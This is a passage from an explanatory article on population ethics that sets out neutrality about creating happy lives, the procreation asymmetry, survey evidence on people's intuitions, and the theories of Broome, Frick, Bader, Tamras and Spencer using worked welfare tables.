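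Asymmetric comparativism avoids this result because it implies that hell is worse for the people living in it than never existing. But the alternative to bliss could instead be a future of mediocre lives that are still worth living, a case Greaves uses against a different view. Asymmetric comparativism implies that the blissful lives are no better for anyone than never existing and that the mediocre lives are no worse. The restriction therefore again implies that bliss is not better than mediocrity, which is the non-identity problem applied to a whole generation.

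Neutrality itself does not imply this, because it concerns only adding beings to a population that otherwise stays the same. So someone can give up the restriction and still be neutral about Eve.

### Broome's argument

Broome shares the intuition of neutrality. Broome thinks most of us believe there is a neutral range of welfare, and that adding someone whose welfare is within it makes the world neither better nor worse. Miserable lives fall below the range, and some people may think that extremely good lives lie above it. Broome doesn't think the intuition is really a worry about scarce resources, because people who go on living also use resources, and we don't welcome their deaths.

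It is natural to take "neither better nor worse" to mean "equally good". Suppose that four people have welfare 7 whatever happens, and that both 6 and 8 are in the neutral range:

| World | The four others | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 each | Never exists |
| B | 7 each | 6 |
| C | 7 each | 8 |

If adding Eve at 6 leaves the world equally good, then A and B are equally good. If adding her at 8 also leaves the world equally good, then A and C are equally good. Two things that are each as good as a third are as good as each other, so B and C must be equally good. But C is clearly better than B, because the same five people exist in both, Eve is better off in C, and nobody is worse off.

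The argument compares only two lives that Eve might have, so it doesn't depend on whether existing is better for her than never existing. It shows that there is at most one level of welfare at which adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Critical-level views include one such level, but on these views adding a happy person at any other level makes the world better or worse.

### Incomparable worlds

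Defenders of neutrality can reply that A is incomparable with both B and C. Broome illustrates incomparability with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must choose between looking after his mother, who desperately needs him, and joining the Free French Forces. Plausibly, neither choice is better, but they are not equally good either. Unlike equal goodness, incomparability is not transitive, so A can be incomparable with B and with C even though C is better than B.

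This makes neutrality consistent, but it lets the addition of a happy being absorb real gains and losses to others. Sam exists in every world below. The first three worlds use numbers from Mogensen's restatement of Broome's argument. The other two illustrate Broome's remark that neutrality can also absorb gains.

| World | Sam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | Never exists |
| Q | 5 | 1 |
| R | 4 | 4 |
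| S | 6 | 1 |
| T | 5 | 5 |

R is better than Q, since the same people exist in both and R has more total welfare and perfect equality. By neutrality, Q is not worse than P. So R is not worse than P either, because if P were better than R, it would also be better than Q. But R differs from P only in that Sam has one point less welfare and Eve exists. Eve's existence, which was supposed to be neutral, has therefore cancelled out Sam's loss.

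T is better than S, again because it has more total welfare and perfect equality. By neutrality, T is not better than P. So S is not better than P either, although Sam gains a point in S and nobody loses anything.

Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". If every good life is neutral, however good, then adding a person may prevent any gain to someone else, however large, from making the world better. Suppose Sam gains a thousand points and Eve exists at 1. If some life for Eve would be good enough to outweigh Sam's gain, then a world where she has that life and Sam stays at 5 is better than the world where Sam gains. By neutrality, even that better world is not better than P, so the world where Sam gains isn't either. A defender can avoid this by putting an upper limit on the neutral range, but then adding lives above the limit makes the world better. If there is a reason to improve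 the world, there is a reason to create those lives.

Broome worries mainly about what neutrality implies for climate change. In 2005 he estimated that climate change would eventually kill tens of millions of people. It will also change how many people are ever born. If neutrality is greedy, the bigger that change, the more harm climate change can do while the outcomes with and without it remain incomparable. So climate change may well be neither better nor worse than no climate change, whether the population ends up larger or smaller. Broome finds this absurd and reluctantly concludes that neutrality about value is false. He also considers giving less weight to future wellbeing, so that population effects centuries from now would hardly count. He rejects this because any discount rate high enough to help would imply that the killings in Caesar's Gallic Wars were far worse than those in the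 Second World War.

Several philosophers think neutrality can survive the objection. In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), Wlodek Rabinowicz argues that neutrality is defensible if we interpret it correctly. Broome's argument relies on the principle that a change is bad overall if it is bad in one respect and neutral in every other. Frick, who calls this the Decomposition Principle, rejects it in *On the survival of humanity* (2017).

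The principle seems to fail for incomparable options in general. If a rough sea crossing would make joining the Free French slightly worse, it does not follow that the student should stay at home. But the student's options are incomparable because so much is at stake on each side. Someone who feels neutral about creating Eve probably thinks that her happiness doesn't count at all, not that it is too important to weigh against Sam's loss. So incomparability gives defenders a consistent view, but it may not be the view that made neutrality attractive.

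Some views make incomparability much more widespread. According to David Heyd, outcomes are incomparable whenever they don't contain exactly the same people. Greaves objects that, on this view, adding one person would not make the outcome worse even if it turned everyone else's life from bliss to hell. Bader's theory treats populations as incomparable only when they differ in size, but Greaves points out that it has the same implication here.

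### Does neutrality count against having children?

Suppose everyone alive would be equally happy whether they had children or let humanity die out. If they had children, a few of the billions of future people would surely be miserable. According to the asymmetry about value, their misery makes the future worse, while the good lives make it neither better nor worse. Holtug infers that extinction would be better, since "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing". As with Nebel's view, the worry also applies to a single couple deciding whether to have a child.

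Mogensen replies that Holtug's inference needs the Decomposition Principle, which anyone who accepts neutrality already has reason to reject. He also argues directly that adding a mixture of good and bad lives need not make the world worse. With Sam, Tommy and Eve as the three people, his example is:

| World | Sam | Tommy | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
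| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life, one good | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The third world is plausibly better than the second, because Eve gains 4 and Tommy loses only 2. Neutrality implies that the second is not worse than the first. So the third is not worse than the first either, even though it contains a life that is not worth living, whose badness the happy life offsets.

Mogensen makes a similar argument against Benatar, using two periods in the life of one person, Davina. Benatar accepts that a painless life with welfare 1 in each period would be no worse for her than never existing. A life with welfare 5 in one period and −1 in the other seems better than the painless life, so it can't be worse for her than never existing, even though it contains some suffering.

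The reply to Holtug works only if there is enough happiness to make up for the misery. If Tommy's welfare were −100, the third world would not be better than the second, and Mogensen's argument would not show that adding Tommy and Eve leaves the world no worse. So on this view, happy lives can offset misery, but they never make the world better than it would have been with nobody added. McMahan called this a canceling function when the good and the bad were in the same life. Here one person's happiness cancels another person's misery, which is harder to accept.

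The reply also depends on the greediness that Broome finds absurd. Someone who says that future happiness absorbs the badness of future misery can't object when a change in population absorbs the badness of climate deaths. And the reply gives no one a reason to keep humanity going, because a future that is incomparable with extinction isn't better than extinction. But if neutrality is true, the reply answers the charge that having children must make the world worse.

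### What people judge when asked

Much of the support for neutrality and the procreation asymmetry comes from intuition, but not everyone shares that intuition. In *Against neutrality about creating happy lives*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he doesn't.

Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, tested how common the intuition is with online surveys in the United States. Participants read about a happy couple with two children who were deciding whether to conceive another. They then judged whether various facts counted morally for having the child, against it, or neither way. One fact was that the child would have an "especially good and happy life", and another was that the child's life would be especially bad and not worth living. A second survey asked the same question about these two facts but used a nine-point scale. The results were very similar:

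| What counted morally | First survey (232 people) | Second survey (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the happiness and the misery | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the misery, as in the asymmetry | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the happiness | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

The order of the questions affected the answers. In the first survey, about 80% of those who judged the miserable life first counted both facts, compared with 68% of those who judged the happy life first. The order had little or no effect on people who did well on three tricky arithmetic problems. Spears takes these results as some evidence that the asymmetry is a quick reaction that people tend to abandon on reflection. Alternatively, people who have just said that misery matters may want to seem consistent.

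Aaron (2022) argues in *Reply to Spears’s ‘The Asymmetry of Population Ethics’* that the surveys don't test the asymmetry properly. Participants may have thought that a happy child would bring joy to the family. Since the couple was undecided, learning that the child would be happy could also have removed a worry, such as the risk of a severe illness. Or the happiness might have weakened the reasons against having the child without being a reason to have it. In all these cases, the closest available answer was that the happiness counts in favour of having the child.

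Spears had tried to rule out effects on the family in a later study of 264 people. Half of them read that everyone except the child would be equally well off either way, and this made no difference to their answers. But the study did not distinguish happiness that gives a reason to create someone from happiness that only cancels a reason not to, so it does not answer Aaron's last objection. That objection is important because defenders of the asymmetry usually agree that happiness can cancel reasons against creating someone.

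That study and an earlier one also varied the quality of the child's life, showing each participant a single level from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). In the earlier study, of 426 people, each step up the scale made participants about 5 percentage points more likely to count the child's quality of life in favour of having the child, and about 9 points less likely to count it against. Aaron points out that even for the best possible life, no more than about 47% in either study counted it in favour. So the three-quarters figure in the first two surveys may overstate how many people reject the asymmetry.

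In his *Reply to Aaron* (2022), Spears accepts that the true proportion is uncertain. But he questions whether the asymmetry is really an intuition people have before theorising, given how much philosophical care it takes to isolate. He also thinks that an intuition only some people share can't outweigh well-supported principles of rational choice. This is a fair challenge to anyone who defends the asymmetry only because it seems obvious, but it doesn't affect someone who has an independent argument for it.

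Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked about the value of the world instead of reasons. Mogensen was one of the authors. Participants imagined adding one person to a world and rated the result from 1 ("much worse") to 7 ("much better"), with 4 meaning "equally good". The new person's happiness was +100, the best bliss imaginable, −100, the worst suffering imaginable, or 0. The first experiment had 157 participants and used a world of one million people at 0. The second had 369 and used either an empty world or one with ten billion people at 0. The average ratings were:

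| World before the addition | Person at +100 | Person at 0 | Person at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million people | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| Nobody | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion people | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

On average, participants thought adding a happy person made the world better, by about as much as adding an unhappy person made it worse. This is evidence against the claim that ordinary people are neutral about adding happy people, but it has three limitations.

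First, the happy person in the experiments was as happy as anyone could be. Broome allows that people may be neutral about ordinary good lives but not about extremely good ones, and the experiments didn't ask about ordinary good lives. Second, someone who thought the two worlds were incomparable couldn't say so on the scale, because its midpoint meant "equally good", the reading of neutrality that Broome had already refuted. In the second experiment such a person could choose "This question doesn't make sense to me / I don't know", but the researchers left the seven people who did so out of the analysis. Third, the mean of 4.74 doesn't show how much people disagreed. Most could have chosen 4 and a minority 6 or 7.

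In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked 402 people which of two happy civilisations they would prefer to come into existence, one ten times larger than the other. A rating above 4 meant a preference for the larger one. The average was 5.12 for 1,000 versus 10,000 people, 4.33 for one million versus ten million, and 3.71 for one billion versus ten billion. So participants preferred more happy people only up to a point, even though the instructions ruled out overpopulation and resource shortages. Some participants still mentioned overcrowding in their comments.

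Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Spears that did ask about ordinary good lives. It compared ten billion people with "many more" at the same quality of life. For excellent lives, 46% of participants thought the larger population was better, but only 35% did for good lives. For bad lives, 69% thought the smaller population was better. Worries about overpopulation probably affected these answers too, but the answers fit neutrality about ordinary good lives better than the other results do.

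Reinstein summarises two expert reviews of Caviola and colleagues' paper for The Unjournal, a project that commissions public evaluations of research. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, was only weakly confident that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because people's judgements may depend on which other populations they could choose. The other reviewer doubted that participants had meaningful views about such unfamiliar choices. Reinstein looked for later experiments on these questions and found none.

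## Do reasons to benefit a being depend on its existing?

People have different intuitions about creating happy lives, so defending the procreation asymmetry to those who don't find it intuitive requires an argument. Frick offers one of the most detailed. On his theory, any reason to give Eve a good life depends on her existing, so an agent who doesn't press the button that would create her isn't ignoring a reason to press it.

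According to Frick, a defender of such a theory must explain two things. The first is why we have reasons to benefit people who exist, for instance by saving their lives, but no similar reason to benefit people by creating them. The second is why a possible child's misery counts against creating the child, but a possible child's happiness doesn't count in favour.

### Why welfare is not something to promote

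Frick thinks most theories fail because they assume that the only proper response to something good is to promote it, which means bringing about as much of it as possible. If welfare should be promoted, then making existing people happier and creating happy people are just two ways of producing more of it. He argues that this assumption gives absurd results for other values. People have strong reasons to treat one another justly, but nobody has a reason to create people only so that they can treat one another justly. If anyone did, no society could be perfectly just, because it could always add more just people.

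He proposes instead that people's welfare matters because people matter. Applied to Eve, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is a matter of moral concern that Eve is not happy only if her welfare matters.
2. Her welfare matters only because Eve herself matters.
3. Eve matters only because she has properties that give her moral status.
4. If Eve never exists, she has no properties.
5. So if Eve never exists, it is not a matter of moral concern that she is not happy.

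Frick adds that if there were a reason to create Eve, failing to act on it would be a matter of moral concern. He concludes that there is no such reason, although he agrees with McMahan that creating her would benefit her noncomparatively.

### Promises and oxygen masks

Promises show a similar pattern. If you have promised to walk a friend's dog tomorrow, you have a reason to walk it. If you know you couldn't keep the promise, you have a reason not to make it. But the fact that you would keep the promise is no reason to make it. Frick explains this by saying that a promise gives your friend a claim on you, and that your reason to keep the promise depends on someone having that claim.

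The pattern also appears outside morality. Lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Mount Everest, but having one is no reason to climb it.

Frick says that promises, climbs and new people each bring a *standard* that applies only if the promise, climb or person exists. On his view, there is a reason to avoid outcomes in which a standard applies and the agent fails it, but no reason to bring about outcomes in which one applies and the agent meets it. He admits that this notion is asymmetrical, so relying on it alone would beg the question, and the argument about Eve's moral status has to come first.

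### The conditional reason

Under Frick's Threshold Requirement for procreation, an agent has a moral reason to ensure that, *if* the agent creates a person, that person's life is at least worth living. The reason is "wide-scope", meaning that it covers the whole conditional. An agent can comply by creating nobody or by creating someone whose life is worth living, and fails only by creating someone whose life is not worth living.

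On a narrow-scope reading, an agent who creates a person acquires a reason to make that person's life worth living. Frick rejects this reading because the reason would arise only if the agent created the person, so it could not count against creating Tommy. Also, if nothing could make Tommy's life worth living, the agent would have a reason to do something impossible.

Two rules, which Frick adapts from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, turn the conditional reason into an ordinary one:

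| Rule | What the agent can no longer change | What the agent has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | The agent creates the person | Make the person's life worth living |
| Rule 2 | The person's life would not be worth living | Not create the person |

Rule 2 gives the agent a reason not to create Tommy. Neither rule gives a reason to create Eve, because her life would be good and the agent can still decide not to create her. Once she exists, Rule 1 gives a reason to make sure her life is worth living.

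Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, points out a gap in Rule 2, which applies only if nothing the agent can do would make the life worth living. Some parents could give a child a good life but foreseeably won't, and the child's misery should count against having the child in that case too.

### The happier child

In the non-identity case, the woman meets the Threshold Requirement whether she has the child at 30 or the child at 80. Frick therefore adds a Selection Requirement: if she is going to create someone, she has a reason to create the child whose life would be better. This reason is *contrastive*, a reason to do one thing rather than another. It favors creating the child at 80 over creating the child at 30, but not over creating no child. A similar requirement covers the pregnant woman who can raise the same child's welfare from 30 to 80.

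Frick supports the Selection Requirement with another comparison to promising. Suppose you can make one person a promise that you would keep well enough, or make someone else the same kind of promise and keep it perfectly. You need not make either promise, but he thinks that if you make one, you have a reason to make the one you would keep perfectly. He also argues that once we create a person, we have a reason to want that person's life to go as well as possible. By having the happier child, the woman brings the world closer to how she would have reason to want it to be.

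If all this works, Frick can solve the non-identity problem without implying that there is a reason to create happy people.

### Does the theory explain the asymmetry?

In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) consider Frick's theory more plausible than earlier ones. But they argue that it explains the asymmetry only by relying on a further asymmetry, which it doesn't explain.

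If every reason to act for someone's sake depended on that person's existing, then an agent who never created Tommy, who would suffer if he existed, would have had no reason not to create him. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, replies that a reason one has *in* a world is different from a reason *against* a world. In a world without Tommy, an agent can still have a reason, for Tommy's sake, against bringing about a world where he exists and suffers. But then it seems that in a world without Eve, an agent could have a reason, for Eve's sake, to bring about a world where she exists and is happy. The argument about moral status doesn't rule this out, because it shows at most that there is nothing to regret for Eve's sake if she never exists. There is a reason not to create Tommy even though, as McMahan pointed out against Benatar, there is nothing to be glad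 about for Tommy's sake if he never exists.

Frick can answer with his claim that ignoring a moral reason must be a matter of moral concern. If an agent ignores the reason not to create Tommy, Tommy exists and suffers. If an agent ignores a supposed reason to create Eve, nobody exists for whose sake this is of concern. This difference is real, but it supports the asymmetry only if we should judge a reason's force by the outcome where the agent ignores it. Someone who thinks that Eve's happiness counts in favour of creating her will look at the outcome where the agent acts on the reason, in which Eve exists and is glad to be alive.

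Bykvist and Campbell also argue that the conditional reason and the two rules do not help to explain the asymmetry. The rules leave open whether there is a reason to create Eve, just as a sign that forbids parking on Sundays leaves open whether you may park on Mondays. One could fill this gap by adding that the Threshold Requirement is the only reason that welfare gives us in procreation, but Frick needs other such reasons to deal with the non-identity problem. He can reply that his explanation of the asymmetry is meant to rest on the argument about moral status, not on the rules.

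Complying with the Threshold Requirement also raises a puzzle. An agent who creates Eve makes the conditional true, and so does something there is a strong moral reason to do. An agent who creates nobody also makes it true. So the theory seems to imply that there is a strong reason for each option, while the intuition was that there is *no* reason to create Eve. A contrastive version solves this problem. If the reason is to make the conditional true rather than false, it doesn't apply to Eve's button, because the agent cannot make the conditional false. But that still doesn't establish that there is no reason to press the button.

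Frick's explanation of the Selection Requirement has a similar difficulty. He says there is no upper limit to how good a life could be, so any actual life falls short of how good it could be. If each shortfall is something to regret for the person's sake, then even a wonderful life gives its creator something to regret, while having no child gives nobody anything to regret. That looks like a reason not to have even a very happy child. If instead the woman would have reason to be pleased with either child's life, and more pleased with the happier one, it is hard to see why this wouldn't also give her a reason to have a happy child rather than none.

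### Are happy lives like kept promises?

Independent support from cases outside procreation would help with these difficulties, and Aaron examines whether the analogies provide any. In one, from Frick's 2020 article, an employer need not hire anyone but could hire either of two people at the same wage. High taxes would leave one of them with much less of that wage, though still an adequate amount. Frick thinks the employer has a reason to hire the other person, even if both choices would do the same amount of good.

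Aaron suspects that people agree with this because they don't want to support a greedy tax system, or because they want their money to go to a person they can identify. He tests the judgement with a case involving two graphic designers. One would keep $4,000 of the fee and the other $5,000, and both amounts are clearly adequate. Both would buy the same computer with the money, but it costs $2,000 in the first designer's country and $3,000 in the second's because of an import tax. Neither choice does more good, and it no longer seems to matter whom one hires. If so, the reason to prefer the happier child probably comes from the additional good in that child's life, which is the kind of explanation Frick wanted to avoid.

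Frick could say that an adequate wage can't be more than adequate, just as nobody can do more than fully keep a promise, while a good life can always be better. This would block the counterexample, but then wages and promises couldn't support the Selection Requirement.

Aaron's objection to the basic analogy with promises is simpler. Suppose you are going to bring your friend some cookies. Promising to bring them and then doing so usually produces no more good than just bringing them, but promising and then not bringing them is bad. So even someone who thinks we should promote the good can agree that you have a reason not to make a promise you would break, and no reason to make one just because you would keep it. A happy life is different because it adds something good for someone.

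Frick can't deny this difference, since he thinks Eve's life would be good for her. He can reply that the difference is relevant only if we have a reason to promote whatever is good for someone, which he rejects. This reply is consistent, but it means the comparison with promises illustrates his view without giving any evidence for it.

Li raises a different doubt by finding the same pattern in beliefs. In Li's example, Jane is deciding whether to buy a book about how much clouds weigh, and she knows she will believe whatever it says. If the book is wrong, she has an epistemic reason not to buy it. If it is right, that alone seems to give her no reason to buy it. Li points out that Frick's explanation can't extend to this case, because beliefs don't have the rights and dignity that people may have. This suggests that the importance of persons may not be what produces the pattern, but it doesn't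 refute Frick's explanation, since, as Li accepts, similar patterns can have different explanations.

### Is a good life only the avoidance of failure?

Chappell objects to what the theory implies about the value of people. "If I create someone, that person's life is worth living" is logically equivalent to "I don't create someone whose life is not worth living". An agent who aims to make the first statement true is therefore only trying to avoid a bad outcome. Chappell thinks this is the right attitude to promises, which have no value in themselves, and where the best you can do after making one is not break it. But he finds it offensive to think of people this way, because a flourishing life would then be no better than a barren rock, since the bad outcome is avoided in both cases.

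Chappell also denies that we need the theory to avoid treating people as interchangeable containers for welfare, as Frick complains the total view does. A utilitarian can hold that each person's welfare matters separately, for that person's own sake, and that this is why we have reason to create happy people. So one can agree with Frick that welfare matters because people matter, and still press Eve's button.

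Two parts of Frick's work weaken Chappell's objection. First, Frick holds that there is always some reason to make an existing person better off, however happy that person already is, so good lives for existing people are more than failures avoided. Second, he doesn't think welfare is all that matters. He argues that his view is compatible with a moral concern for humanity's survival, which he connects with humanity's final value (its value for its own sake). He can therefore prefer an inhabited world to a barren rock. But if humanity's survival is already secure, this concern doesn't seem to be a reason to create Eve. It also doesn't make Eve's happiness, which was Chappell's concern, a reason to create her.

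Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, openly accepts the one-sided picture, on which there are moral reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but none to promote what is good for them. What is bad for an individual includes unfulfilled potential, which Aaron measures by what members of that individual's kind can achieve. If we can create either a person who will live happily to thirty or a different person who will live happily to seventy, we have a reason to create the second rather than the first, because the shorter life falls further short of what a human life can be. The theory also allows for reasons to benefit people who exist, because benefits reduce how far their lives fall short.

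This deals with the non-identity problem without comparing a person's life with their non-existence. But Aaron allows that every life, however good, may leave some potential unfulfilled. If so, there seems to be a reason against creating even Eve, and her happiness can't be a reason for creating her. The theory would then need to explain how her happiness can outweigh or cancel the reason against, which is the problem McMahan raised about goods that only cancel.

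### Bader's shortened lives

Bader also holds that the goodness of welfare is conditional on existence, but he explains the asymmetry very differently. On the view in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, only good lives are incomparable with never existing, whereas Bader thinks all lives are. He also holds that one outcome's being better than another consists entirely in its being better for persons. So Eve's existence does not make the world better, and Tommy's does not make it worse.

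Bader thinks this is a more promising starting point than the total view. If the world were better with Eve in it, one would have to explain why that is no reason to create her. On his view there is no such reason, and he only needs to find an additional reason against creating Tommy.

He finds it in a consistency constraint on choice. Suppose Tommy would live for 64 years, and his life would get worse by one point every year. Halving the length of his life over and over gives this series:

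| Length of Tommy's life | Value of the life for Tommy |
|---|---|
| 64 years | −64 |
| 32 years | −32 |
| 16 years | −16 |
| 8 years | −8 |
| … | … |
| Limit: no life | Undefined |

Each life in the series is better than the one before, and none is the best, because there is always a shorter one. An ideal agent who could end Tommy's life at any moment would do so whenever this made the life better. Tommy could not be alive after a year, because the agent would have ended his life at six months. He could not be alive after six months either, because the agent would have ended his life at three. The same is true of every moment after the start, so Tommy could not be alive at any moment. The agent therefore can't both create Tommy and shorten his life whenever there is reason to.

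Bader's constraint is that one should not do something if one should prevent *all* of its effects. Creating Tommy violates this constraint, so the only option it allows is not creating him, even though that is not better than creating him.

The argument doesn't work in reverse for Eve. Her life gets better the longer it lasts, but an agent who kept extending it would only make it very long or endless, and it would still be a life. So creating her violates no constraint. The reason not to cut her life short doesn't give anyone a reason to start it.

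Bader can handle the non-identity problem without a special principle, because he allows comparisons between populations of the same size even if they contain different people. On his view, the outcome with the child at welfare level 80 is better than the one with the child at welfare level 30.

The argument assumes that every good or bad in a life counts for less the shorter the life is, as in Bader's account of what makes a life miserable. It also assumes that there is no shortest possible life. If a conscious life had to last at least a tenth of a second, the series would end with a miserable life of that length and could not continue by small steps to no life at all. Bader suggests that misery takes time, but no minimum amount of it. That may be true, but it is strange for the case against creating Tommy to depend on it.

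Lives that begin well cause another problem. Suppose a life would gain a point a year for twenty years and then lose a point a year for sixty, ending at −40. The best length for this life is twenty years, so an agent who shortened it only when this made it better would still create it. Bader offers two responses:

- **Compare each shortened life only with the full life.** Every shorter version is better than −40. An agent who could only end the life now or let it run to the end would therefore always end it now, so the life could never begin. This gives a reason against creating it, but only by ignoring the option of stopping at twenty.
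- **Accept a narrower asymmetry.** There is a reason not to extend the life beyond twenty years, but no reason against creating it. This is hard to accept for real parents, who can't choose when their child's life will end.

In any case, real parents can't do what the ideal agent does, so one may wonder why they should care about its choices. Bader can reply that the ideal agent only reveals a fact about the life itself. Tommy's life is miserable because it is better the sooner it ends, which also explains why no one should create it.

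### Welfare in the background

In *Well-being, procreative reasons and normative background conditions*, Tamras (2025) holds that a possible child's welfare is a background condition that enables, disables or strengthens other reasons. It does not, on this account, directly give anyone a reason for or against having the child. Suppose a couple would love to raise a child together. On a view like this, the prospect of a good life for the child could allow their wish to count as a reason, and the prospect of an even better life could strengthen that reason. If the child would be miserable, their wish might not count at all.

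There are no other reasons to press Eve's button, so her welfare has nothing to enable or strengthen, and the agent has no reason to press it. As it stands, the account also gives no reason to press a button that would create Tommy, but no reason *not* to press it either, so creating him would be pointless rather than wrong. Tamras acknowledges that the account does not fully establish a reason against creating miserable lives, and suggests ways of extending it.

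### Is existence still good for the being?

All three theories leave room for the claim that Eve's life would be a good one, but they differ about how it compares with never existing and about how Tommy's life affects the world:

| Theory | Is Eve's life good for her? | Is it better for her than never existing? | Is the world worse with Tommy in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick | Yes, noncomparatively | No | Yes |
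| Bader | It is worth living | No, the two are incomparable | No, the two worlds are incomparable |
| Tamras | It can be | The theory fits either answer | The theory fits either answer |

Comparativism, if true, would cause the most trouble for Bader's view. He holds that what is better for persons determines which outcome is better, and that we have reason to bring about better outcomes. If existing were better for Eve than never existing, and nobody else were affected, he would have to accept that there is a reason to press her button. Frick denies that existing is better for her, but his theory doesn't depend on this. Even if it were better for her, he could still say that any reason to do what is better for Eve depends on her existing.

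## Do only the complaints of beings who exist count?

If someone creates Tommy and his life is miserable, Tommy can complain about it, but if nobody presses the button that would create Eve, she can't complain because she never exists. As Aaron notes, Parfit saw that this difference would explain the procreation asymmetry if the basic aim of morality were to avoid reasonable complaints. For the half of the asymmetry about happy lives, Pummer says there are no "ghostly" complaints, borrowing the phrase from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski.

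The explanation is simple, but who exists to complain depends on what the agent does. Philosophers have disagreed about how to handle this.

### Counting only actual people

According to moral actualism, an act is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good for actual people as the outcome of every alternative. Actual people are those who exist given what the agent in fact does. An agent who ignores Eve's button does nothing wrong, because Eve is then not actual and her absence isn't worse for anyone who is. But an agent who creates Tommy acts wrongly, because Tommy is then actual and never existing would have been better for him.

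The theory has trouble with acts that nobody performs. If the agent decides not to create Tommy, the misery he would have had doesn't count, so it would have been permissible to create him. Spencer (2021), in *The procreative asymmetry and the impossibility of elusive permission*, calls this an elusive permission, because the agent would lose it by using it. Spencer argues that there are no such permissions, because a fact can make an act permissible only if it would still hold if the agent performed the act. Tommy's nonexistence would no longer hold if the agent created him. Beliefs seem to work the same way. If a man's evidence suggests that he would be a good politician, but his believing it would be strong evidence that he wouldn't, it doesn't seem permissible for him to believe it.

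The view that only the complaints of beings who exist count has a worse problem if the agent must create either Tommy, at −5, or a different child, Zeke, at −100. Whichever child the agent creates, the view implies that the agent should have created the other.

The philosopher Caspar Hare described another theory, which Campbell and Kaczmarek call conditional maximisation. An option is permissible if no alternative would contain more welfare for the people who would exist if the agent chose that option, counting non-existence as zero. Creating Tommy fails this test whether or not the agent does it. Creating Eve and not creating her both pass.

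Spencer's own theory, stable actualism, combines the two tests. An option passes if it is best both for actual people and for the people who would exist if the agent chose it. If any options pass, they alone are permissible. If none passes, the theory does not settle which options are permissible, and Spencer offers two ways to complete it. Hardline actualism implies that every option is then wrong. Under hierarchical actualism, the agent should minimise "regret", which is how much worse an option is than the best alternative for the people who would exist if the agent chose that option.

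| Theory | Tommy (−5) or nobody | Tommy (−5) or Zeke (−100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral actualism | Creating Tommy is wrong if the agent does it, but permissible if the agent doesn't | The agent should have created the other child |
| Conditional maximisation | Creating Tommy is wrong either way | Both options are wrong |
| Stable actualism, hardline | Creating Tommy is wrong either way | Both options are wrong |
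| Stable actualism, hierarchical | Creating Tommy is wrong either way | The agent must create Tommy, with a regret of 5 instead of 100 |

Stable actualism has the surprising implication that there can be a duty to create Eve, but nobody ever violates it. If the agent presses the button that creates her, pressing it was a duty, because Eve exists and her life is better for her than never existing. If the agent doesn't press it, both options were permissible. Spencer thinks this matches how people should feel afterwards, which is glad if they created her and neither glad nor regretful if they didn't.

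Broome finds it implausible that what one ought to do depends on what one does. The philosopher Krister Bykvist adds that such a theory is a poor guide to action, since agents would have to know what they will do before they could work out what is permissible. Spencer replies that an agent can still rule out every option that would be wrong if chosen. That is enough to avoid wrongdoing, but it also means that the duty to create Eve can never help anyone decide to create her.

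Spencer assumes, in line with Limited Comparativism, that existing can be better for Eve than never existing, but only if she exists. Campbell and Kaczmarek point out that theories of this kind don't need the assumption. One can add up the welfare of actual people in each outcome, and even a noncomparativist can agree that an outcome with Eve contains more of her welfare than one without her.

The non-identity problem is harder for stable actualism. If a woman has a child with a welfare level of 30 when she could have had a different child with a level of 80, the theory implies that having the child at 30 was her duty. Spencer accepts this, and argues that anyone who believes in the asymmetry should hesitate to call her choice wrong. Not having the child at 80 is permissible when considered separately, and so is having the child at 30, so it is puzzling that doing both should be wrong. The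 argument needs two principles, one about combining choices and one about removing options, which Spencer finds plausible but not certain.

In *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret*, Chappell (2021) responds to Spencer by defending a modest partiality towards people who exist anyway. This partiality also explains why existing people seem to come first, but it leaves some reason to create Eve, so it is an alternative to the asymmetry rather than a defence of it.

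### Wilma's choice

Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that all these theories can require someone to make sacrifices to create a happy child. In their example, Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. Having a child, even a miserable one, would meet her emotional needs. If she took a cure before conceiving, her child, Pebbles, would be happy, but the cure would be very expensive and would damage Wilma's health.

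| Option | Wilma | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | Never exists |
| Miserable child | 12 | −1 |
| Happy child | 2 | 10 |

It is clearly wrong for Wilma to have the miserable child. If there is no duty to create happy people, she should at least be allowed to have no child, since having the happy child would leave her 8 points worse off. But the verdicts of these theories depend on whose welfare counts, which changes with what she does:

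| If Wilma has | Who counts | Value of no child | Value of miserable child | Value of happy child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No child | Wilma | 10 | **12** | 2 |
| The miserable child | Wilma and Pebbles | 10 | 11 | **12** |
| The happy child | Wilma and Pebbles | 10 | 11 | **12** |

If Wilma has no child, she is the only person who counts, and she would have been better off with the miserable child. So moral actualism and conditional maximisation both imply that she has acted wrongly. Moral actualism even implies that she should have had the miserable child. If she does have the miserable child, Pebbles counts too, and having the happy child would have been better. Wilma can avoid wrongdoing only by having the happy child.

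Stable actualism doesn't help. If Wilma has no child, no option passes both tests. Hardline actualism then implies that everything she could have done was wrong. On hierarchical actualism, the regret is 2 for having no child, 1 for having the miserable child and 0 for having the happy child, so she must have the happy child.

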